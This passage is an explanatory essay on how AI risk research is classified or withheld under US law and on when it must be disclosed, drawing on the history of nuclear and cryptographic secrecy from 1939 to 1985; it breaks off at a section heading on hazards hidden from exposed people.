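# Secret research on AI risks: how it is classified and when it must be disclosed

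## What is kept secret, who decides, and what a duty to disclose would require

Governments and companies that study the dangers of artificial intelligence keep some of their findings secret. A government laboratory may test whether a new AI model can break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon, and share the result only with officials who have a security clearance. A company may run a similar test on its own model and publish only a paragraph about the result, or nothing. They often have good reasons for secrecy, since others could use a full account of how a model carried out an attack as instructions. But secrecy also keeps the results from people whom the danger threatens, and sometimes from people who could reduce it.

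Whether someone who knows of a danger has a duty to tell others depends on what is secret, who made it secret, and who has not been told. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. In AI, it mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and most of the rules in dispute are American.

### Classification under Executive Order 13526

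Classified information is information that a government has marked as secret because its release could damage national security. In the United States, the president sets most of the rules, and the current ones are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). A separate statute covers nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data. The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, treated it as the source of the rules in August 2026, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). None of the notices that ISOO (2026) had listed by early November announced a replacement.

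An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has "original classification authority", the power to declare something secret for the first time.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official judges that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

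The second condition matters a great deal for AI because a company that tests its own model with its own staff and money produces information that the government neither owns nor controls. On a plain reading, the order gives no official the power to classify the result, however alarming it is. Government contracts and grants change this. A contractor or grantee who believes a result needs classification must protect it and send it to the competent agency, which has 30 days to decide.

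The eight categories include military plans and foreign relations. Three others could easily cover AI tests: scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure; and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.

Classification has three levels. "Confidential" applies where disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, "Secret" where the damage would be serious, and "Top Secret" where it would be exceptionally grave. An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about whether to classify must not do so. This last rule gives nobody a right to take the matter to court, which weakens it.

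Few people hold original authority. It belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and those to whom they delegate it in writing. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted 1,661 delegations at 19 agencies, 694 of them at the Top Secret level. Nearly all daily marking is "derivative", meaning that a person with a clearance copies or summarises secret material, or follows a classification guide, and carries the marking over to a new document. The quality of the guides therefore matters, and ISOO found faults in eight of the nine it examined in fiscal 2024. The nine came from the State Department, a defense research agency and the Commerce Department (the parent of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre).

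The order requires the classifying official to name a date or event on which secrecy ends. If the official cannot name an earlier one, the default is 10 years, which the official may extend to 25. Human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction may stay secret for longer. Even 10 years is a long time to keep a test of an AI model secret when its maker may replace the model within months. The end date is also less firm in practice. Goitein (2023), in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, her Senate testimony for the Brennan Center for Justice, described how several agencies review old records in turn before releasing them, which guarantees a backlog. Political will can also end secrecy early. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, reported that the president let his acting intelligence director decide what to declassify, and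 that a former official feared this could expose cyber exploits and get people killed.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. They may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security" either. This last ban would probably cover a theory of how neural networks learn, but probably not a test of whether a model can find flaws in a power grid's software, since that is applied work plainly tied to national security. The bans on hiding misconduct and embarrassment are therefore likely to limit the classification of most AI risk research more than the ban on classifying basic science does.

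### Withholding without classification

Much sensitive government information is unclassified. "Controlled unclassified information" (CUI) is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect or to circulate only within limits. The category dates from 2010, but by the end of fiscal 2024 only half of federal agencies had finished their policies for it, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). An agency cannot refuse a Freedom of Information Act request just because a record is marked CUI; it still needs one of the act's nine exemptions. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a proposal, sent to Congress in June 2026, that would let the defense secretary exempt some CUI about defense vulnerabilities from the act if he concluded that the harm of disclosure outweighed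 the public interest.

Companies can also use trade secret law, which protects business information that is valuable because competitors lack it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Details of how a company trains or tests a model can qualify. A non-disclosure agreement binds the individual who signs it, and governments use these too. Defense One's *The D Brief* (2025) relayed a Washington Post report on a draft memo that would require Pentagon staff, likely more than 5,000 of them, to sign one. Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, whether or not it is classified, though they generally do not apply to published research. A researcher can also decide not to publish.

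A company's decision to withhold a test result is harder to contest than formal classification. A classified document is marked with the identity of the person who classified it, the reason and the date the classification expires. A company can leave a result unpublished without recording any of these, and outsiders may have no way to learn that the result exists.

"Nominally secret" is a working term, with no standing in law, for the wide range of information between full secrecy and publication. It covers information marked or treated as secret even though its existence or outline is known, and information withheld without being classified. Examples are a secret test that a minister has mentioned in a speech, and a dangerous capability that a company describes in one sentence while withholding the evidence.

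### What is secret, and from whom

At least four things about a piece of research can be kept secret: its existence, its findings, its methods, and the rule that officials applied to the result. The least familiar of these is a secret rule, such as the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises this benchmark because outsiders cannot know where the threshold lies or how consistently officials apply it.

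Those exposed to the danger, those who can fix the problem, legislators, regulators, allied governments and the public might hear about the research, and they need different things.

Take an invented case. A government laboratory gives a model 50 attempts, in a simulation, to seize control of the pumps in a town's waterworks. The model succeeds 9 times. Its method combines a particular series of prompts with a flaw in the pumps' login software that nobody had noticed before, and anyone who had the full recipe could repeat the attack the next day. The laboratory could divide the information like this:

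| Audience | What the laboratory tells them | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed: the towns that run the pumps | Attackers could take over this type of pump through its remote login | Disconnect remote access |
| Those who can fix it: the pump maker and the model's developer | The location of the flaw (to the maker); the success rate on this kind of task (to the developer) | Write a patch; restrict the model |
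| Legislators, in closed session | The finding and the threshold applied | Judge whether the agencies responded properly |
| The water regulator | The finding and the type of pump | Check that towns have acted |
| Allied governments | The finding and the type of pump | Warn their own waterworks |
| The public | That a model passed a danger threshold in a test on water systems; the pump type once a patch exists | Press for better protection |

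Nobody outside the laboratory receives the full method, but every audience learns something it can use. Security researchers use the term "coordinated disclosure" for telling the pump maker first and the public after an agreed delay.

The finding cannot always be separated from the method. The pump maker learns a good part of the method when it learns where the flaw is. For some discoveries, the finding alone reveals most of the secret, since a rival who knows that a thing can be done, and roughly where to look, may need little else. (Risks that come from the spread of true information are known as information hazards.) Withholding the method also creates a problem, because towns that receive only the finding cannot check it and must trust the laboratory when it asks them to spend money.

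US rules allow a finding to be separated from a secret method. Executive Order 13526 requires the originating agency to indicate which portions of a document are classified and which are not. If the secret part is small, the classifier must, whenever practicable, move it to a separate addendum or prepare a version that can circulate more widely. But officials may also classify a compilation of harmless items if together they reveal something new that meets the standard for secrecy. An official could try to use that rule to withhold the whole waterworks test. Still, the need to keep a method secret does not by itself justify withholding the finding.

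### Legal, professional and moral duties

A duty of disclosure requires telling a given audience about a risk. A duty to warn is narrower because it is owed only to identifiable people or operators who face a danger. Neither duty means much until someone has settled who owes it, how certain the danger must be, who must be told, how much they must be told and how soon. People who agree that "the public has a right to know" can still disagree about all of these questions.

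A duty to disclose can be legal, professional or moral. A legal duty comes from a statute, regulation, contract or court, and breaking it can bring a penalty. For example, a law may require developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. A professional duty comes from a role and its code. Engineering codes commonly put public safety above the client's wishes, and engineers who breach them may lose their licence or reputation. A moral duty can exist without a rule, and the strongest arguments for one come from people whom governments exposed to hazards without telling them.

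Legal, professional and moral duties can conflict. Suppose the tester in the waterworks case learns that the agency has classified everything and warned no town. Secrecy law forbids her to call the waterworks, but her profession may expect her to get the finding to someone who can act on it, and she may believe that morality demands it. Her legal option is to challenge the classification from inside the system. Under the order, people with authorized access who believe in good faith that a marking is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, without retribution and with a right of appeal. The Steady State's *An Open Letter to Current Federal National Security Employees Regarding Classification* (2026), from a group of former national security officials, goes further and calls this a duty. The duty is limited, because the challenger may speak only to others inside the system.

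The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that federal employees had brought hundreds of such challenges in one year and that 8% succeeded. Members of the public cannot bring these challenges, but they can request a declassification review of particular records. Appeals of both kinds go to an interagency panel, which is too backlogged to help a town with a vulnerable pump. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting there in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline.

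### How much is classified, and how much needs to be

Nobody knows how much the US government classifies today. The last count, for fiscal 2017, was 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or roughly 840 derivative decisions for each original. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, explains that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent. Even the 2017 figure is uncertain, since ISOO had warned in an earlier report that agencies estimated their derivative decisions by sampling. The National Archives put the yearly cost of the system at over $18.39 billion when it released the 2017 figures. The volume is probably still rising, since Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to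 improve classified information handling* referred in November 2026 to the Pentagon's "growing volume of classified material".

Overclassification means marking information secret when its release would not do enough damage to justify secrecy. Goitein also uses the word for classifying information at too high a level or keeping it secret too long. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* points out that the lack of an agreed definition hampers official reviews. It is also a reason to be careful with any estimate of the percentage of information that is overclassified.

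The best-known estimates of overclassification are insiders' judgments. Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004) reports that Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon counterintelligence official, told a hearing that half of classified information was improperly classified. ISOO's director at the time thought the share might be even higher in cases that required judgment. Goitein cites a Reagan-era National Security Council official who believed that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. She also cites a 1970 Pentagon task force on science, which concluded that the amount of classified scientific and technical information could usefully be cut by perhaps as much as 90%. The task force's estimate is the most relevant to research, but it is more than fifty years old.

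Actual measurements are fewer and lower. Auditors sampled records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. They judged 24% of the withdrawals clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006). Those were historical records that had once been public, so the rate may not hold for new secrets. In fiscal 2024, ISOO inspectors found errors in 34% of 161 classified documents, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, which is little evidence of whether the contents needed protection. None of these figures comes from a random sample of current secrets.

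Officials no longer dispute that too much information is classified. In August 2025, ISOO's director wrote to the president about "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification". The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists overclassification among the board's main concerns. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quoted the Pentagon's deputy head on procedures that lead to "incorrect classifications", which he hopes to reduce with AI tools.

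The estimates cover everything the government classifies, including a diplomat's description of a wedding in Dagestan, marked Confidential in 2006, so they don't show that half of all secret AI tests could safely be published. A working recipe for an attack is much closer to what the system exists to protect. But the estimates do undermine the assumption that information marked secret must be dangerous. Goitein attributes overclassification to incentives: officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying wrongly, and agencies have no mechanism for identifying employees who do it.

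## Nuclear and cryptographic research under secrecy, 1939 to 1985

In early 1939, scientists in Europe had just discovered fission, in which a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus and can split it, releasing energy. If each split also freed enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. The people most anxious to keep the discovery secret were physicists, who had no power to classify anything.

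### The fission papers, 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his response from his papers and from interviews with other physicists. In Britain, Szilard had patented his early ideas and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was in the form he then had in mind.

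Once the discovery of fission made a nuclear chain reaction plausible, Szilard took the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the chain reaction would work and take precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group, that a cable might follow if scientists in New York agreed to hold back results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons.

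The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked withholding it but accepted a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. His friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

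Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team feared losing credit for being first, as well as money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. They also expected private copies of papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and they had read an American news release which wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already published their result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but the French cable cited the news release, so Weart's version is better supported.

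Joliot's team in France then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true value is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German scientists wrote to their education ministry and the War Office, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. Publication therefore alerted both sides, so anyone who argues that Joliot was wrong to publish has to consider the British warning as well as the German one.

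Secrecy returned piecemeal. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, finally told him to. Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to hold back a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium.

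The carbon measurement is the best evidence that this secrecy mattered. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. But the French, and the British after them, also favoured heavy water and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, so publishing the withheld measurement could have corrected their view too.

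These private favours became a system because of a mistake in June 1940. Two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's route because they had not seen its connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had meanwhile obtained a committee on publications at the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors proposing a voluntary plan. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to a subcommittee of six and then told the editors its decision. Authors whose papers were withheld could expect later publication with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. The parent committee covered every field of possible military interest, and the arrangement was still nominally in effect in June 1945. TIME reported at one point that so little new research was free of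 secrecy that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

The government had no part in this self-censorship. When Szilard raised secrecy with the official uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. The scientists succeeded in 1940 after failing in 1939 partly because France was collapsing and few could still call the danger remote. Breit also had the National Academy's prestige behind him, and a few editors handled nearly all important American physics papers. Szilard had noticed that withholding a paper hurts a young physicist more than a famous one. He suggested paying young physicists compensation, but this was never done.

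### The Smyth Report and information "born secret"

The Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and kept it secret until the bombing of Hiroshima. On 12 August 1945, three days after Nagasaki, it released Henry Smyth's history of the project to the public. Smyth argued in his preface that citizens could not decide nuclear policy wisely without information. The Army also wanted to show thousands of project scientists what they could disclose. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, warned in a foreword that anyone who disclosed more faced severe penalties.

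Smyth and the project's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worked from written release rules. A fact had to help people understand the project or be useful to American science. It also had to meet at least one of three further tests: competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it, it had no real bearing on making bombs, or a team of fifteen in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. Under the last test, a secret was worth keeping only if a rival would need a lot of time or money to discover it.

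The Smyth Report explained fission, reactors, the methods of separating uranium and the organisation of the project. It left out implosion (the method of compressing plutonium used in the Nagasaki bomb), the critical masses and most of the industrial know-how. Critics thought it still gave too much away, and a Soviet translation appeared in 1946. But its largest revelation was that these methods had worked, and Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was possible.

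Congress then replaced wartime orders with a statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission and a new category, Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. The only exception was data the commission had decided it could safely release. The 1954 Act kept this structure but let private companies build reactors and gave them a way to get access to Restricted Data.

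Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that Restricted Data, unlike ordinary classified information, is secret from its creation, whoever creates it, even a student working alone. The government need not own or control it. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that others will use it to do so, faces fines and prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

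Defenders of the doctrine can argue that a working design is equally dangerous whether a spy stole it or a student derived it, and that an ordinary classification system would not cover the student's design. But the student may have no way to know where the restricted information begins, because the details that would tell him are also secret. Whether an AI model's output can be Restricted Data is a later version of the same problem. The doctrine also makes outside checks harder. As *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a reference text on the system, explains, agencies can withhold Restricted Data from Freedom of Information Act requests under an exemption for secrets protected by statute, and courts have reportedly examined such claims less closely than claims under executive orders.

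The government could still declassify Restricted Data when it wanted to, and in early 1951 it declassified some to prosecute Ethel and Julius Rosenberg for espionage.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

One wartime secret was the question of whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They discussed whether the heat of a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and so produce a much larger explosion by fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Teller asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If it could, and if each heated region released enough energy to ignite the next, the reaction would spread through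 the whole atmosphere.

The fullest surviving answer is report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei heat the air with the rate at which hot electrons cool it. The electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them, and this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. A reaction can spread only if the heating exceeds the cooling.

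Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, every collision in which two nuclei touched produced a reaction. They credited each reaction with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and supposed at first that all of this energy stayed where it was released. They then calculated a "safety factor":

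safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

A factor below 1 would mean that the air could burn. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 beyond 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees, or thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun).

They went on to ask whether a bomb could create such conditions. A small pocket of hot air would not be enough, because the reaction products would escape before giving up their energy. The heated sphere had to be about 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, whereas the first test device contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. At most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy would go into this kind of heating. A deuterium bomb might be more dangerous, since it would lose less energy as radiation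 inside the bomb. But Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the abstract's estimate that such a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even in a large enough mass of hot air, radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and take extra energy from them, which would quench the reaction over a distance that is short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

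The figure of 1.6 is a ratio of energies under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and nobody can convert it into a probability of disaster. The physicists still left open a "distant" possibility that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

Sources differ on whether Oppenheimer visited his superior, Arthur Compton, in July 1942 to report the danger. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that an alarmed Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, while Bethe found the reaction incredibly unlikely. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said that he himself would not have bothered to make the trip. According to Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear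 Weapon Development* (1969), Oppenheimer went to tell Compton about the fusion weapon. He may well have raised both the danger and the weapon.

According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations that had reassured everyone else, and he remained afraid. If so, the official who was warned of the danger was not given the evidence against it. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had set a limit on the acceptable risk and that the calculated risk was slightly below it. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives it as three in a million, which is nine times higher. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, and found nothing in LA-602 that could be used to derive one. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

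By the Trinity test in July 1945, people at the test site knew the question well enough that Fermi took joking bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. Groves was displeased at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). The public had no chance to object before the test, and Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no evidence that the scientists ever told civilian leaders of the risk.

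Bethe explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946 why neither air nor water would explode, but LA-602, which contained the full calculation, stayed secret until February 1973. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, published a more complete analysis in an open journal. They calculated that igniting even an ocean with twenty times the actual share of deuterium would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

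The theorists were right, and no one has shown that secrecy made their calculation worse. The procedural objection is that a few people who were building the bomb, or working with those who were, judged a risk to everyone else. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who had not specialised in nuclear work, raised a similar objection with Bethe in 1946, before an underwater test. He thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider, and feared a backlash against science if the public later found the evidence flimsy.

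Weapons laboratories also made mistakes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses the Castle Bravo test of 1954, for which Los Alamos scientists left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model. The bomb yielded about 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they expected. An outside physicist with the right data might have caught this factual error, though nobody can know whether one would have.

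Other estimates of global harm stayed secret longer. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, a ten-page Los Alamos report by Reines from 1947, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air. Its cover records a change to unclassified, with reviews in January and June 2024. It is hard to see what justified such a long delay, since the estimate is of little use to a weapon designer and the public has an obvious interest in it.

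### The *Progressive* case, 1979

*United States v. The Progressive* was the main court test of the doctrine that information could be born secret. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, toured weapons plants, interviewed scientists and officials, and used public material to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons but hid little from anyone able to build them. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The Department of Energy obtained the text beforehand, and the government asked a federal court to block publication.

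This was a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. US courts rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government now argued that its case was different because Congress had authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act. It conceded that much of the physics was public, but said the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

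Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against Morland's article on 26 March 1979. He reasoned that the article could help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, whereas the Pentagon Papers had been history. He doubted that the public needed the technical details to debate disarmament. He accepted that wrongly stopping the article would damage a free press, but thought that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights left. Before ruling, he had suggested that a panel of experts help the two sides agree on deletions, but the magazine declined. Zhang and Henderson add that he seems to have treated the article's potential to cause injury as showing that the publisher had "reason to believe" it would, which leaves little of the statute's requirement about state of mind.

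The reasoning is strongest if the article was the missing piece, and events soon made that doubtful. In May a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it after declassifying it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected weapons information as a hobby, then set out much of the same material in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

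The appeals court therefore never ruled on the injunction. The government could say that a judge had accepted its argument, and the magazine could say that the secret had not justified six months of censorship. It remained undecided whether the Constitution allows Congress to make a private person's own deductions secret.

### Cryptography and the NSA

Cryptographers faced a similar conflict in the same years. Before the 1970s most serious research on codes took place inside governments. In the United States it took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. A group at MIT followed in 1977 with a practical system. That July an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen,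 warned an engineering society that its cryptography conferences might break export control law. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself, because the university could more easily defend a professor.

The NSA feared that published research would give foreign governments codes it could not break, and might expose weaknesses in American codes. But banks and companies needed good encryption too. Unlike withholding a fission measurement in 1940, withholding better encryption made ordinary citizens less safe by leaving private messages exposed.

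In April 1978 the government used a stronger law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, against two groups of inventors. Under the act, if a defense agency finds that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The act applies to inventions in which the government has no property interest, so it covers private work that the executive order on classification does not. An inventor who disobeys risks up to two years in prison. One order went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for an encryption device. The other went to Carl Nicolai and three partners, who had used their own money to design a scrambler for telephone and radio calls.

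Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within about two months. It lifted the order on Nicolai's group in October. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then publicly called for a dialogue with researchers but warned that unrestricted publication could damage national security. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, in which mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators met with the agency's general counsel.

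In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system of prepublication review, in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or a delay and had to explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee that included outsiders could consider disputes, but an author who disagreed could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that restraints would discourage the research that private security depended on, and that the NSA should protect itself by staying ahead of everyone else.

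Some cryptographers sent papers to the NSA, which objected to few of them, while others never took part. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. A reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who posted it on the internet.

Breit's committee had asked for more than the NSA did and received almost complete cooperation, because nearly all the authors wanted to win the war and a few editors controlled the journals. The NSA was requesting voluntary cooperation in peacetime from people who disagreed about whom its secrecy protected, and a single reader could undo an agreement by sharing a paper over a network.

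### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open science. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested in January 1982 that other fields might need a review system like the one for cryptography. That August the Pentagon objected to papers at an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew more than 100.

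The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. The panel, which had access to secret briefings, reported in September 1982 that the Soviet Union had gained much military value from Western technology, but that open scientific communication and universities had contributed little to it. Most came through other channels, such as espionage and equipment sales. The panel recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning keeping the lead through faster research. Secrecy can also harm the side that imposes it. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* gives the example of the British navy, which chose an inferior gun-control system in 1912 and 1913 largely because it kept the selection secret, and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland.

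Corson's panel wanted most university research to have no restrictions and a small part to be classified. Between the two it saw a narrow grey area. Research belonged there only if all of these conditions held:

- the technology was developing quickly, and the time from basic science to application was short;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
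- a transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or other sources guarded the information equally well.

For such work, the panel suggested that government contracts could require authors to send manuscripts to the funding agency when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes. If it failed to persuade the authors, its remaining option would be to classify the work.

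President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued on 21 September 1985, defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. These results were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, agencies were to classify it and could impose no other restrictions except those in statutes.

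An agency therefore had to classify the work or leave it open. But the directive made an exception for statutes, so export controls, the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act still applied. It gave researchers no right to sue, and it did not cover research that a company funds itself and keeps private. Most tests that AI companies now run on their own models would probably count as proprietary work under the directive's definition.

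### What patent secrecy did to later invention

The Corson panel assumed that secrecy slows research but had little data on how much. The economist Daniel Gross later studied the question in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), using secrecy orders from the Second World War. The patent office had ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 applications secret, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could follow what happened to the inventions afterwards.

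He compared these inventions with others from the same period and similar technical fields, using citations in later patents to measure how much other inventors built on them. He also compared firms' patenting before and after the war in the fields where they had received orders. Inventors built less on the hidden inventions. Firms moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift lasted for years after the orders ended. The orders also appear to have delayed the commercial use and wider spread of the technology. But they seem to have done what officials wanted, since they kept the inventions out of public view during the war.

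Patent officials chose inventions for secrecy based on their military value, and such inventions might have had fewer civilian successors anyway, or have lost their market when the war ended. Comparing inventions within the same field and period reduces this problem but does not remove it. Citations also miss anything that people learned without patenting it, and the atomic bomb project handled its patents separately. Most importantly, Gross could measure the loss of later inventions but not any attacks that secrecy prevented. His results therefore support counting lost research as a real harm of secrecy, but they cannot show whether it outweighs the harm that secrecy may have prevented.

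## What was owed to people exposed to secret hazards, 1947 to 2015

The inventors in Gross's study lost patents and markets to secrecy. Officials never told other people about the hazards they were exposed to, so those people lost the chance to refuse the risk, see a doctor about it or sue over it. Courts and official inquiries spent half a century deciding what officials had owed these people, mostly in cases about radiation and poison gas.

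### The Atomic Energy Commission's instruction of 1947

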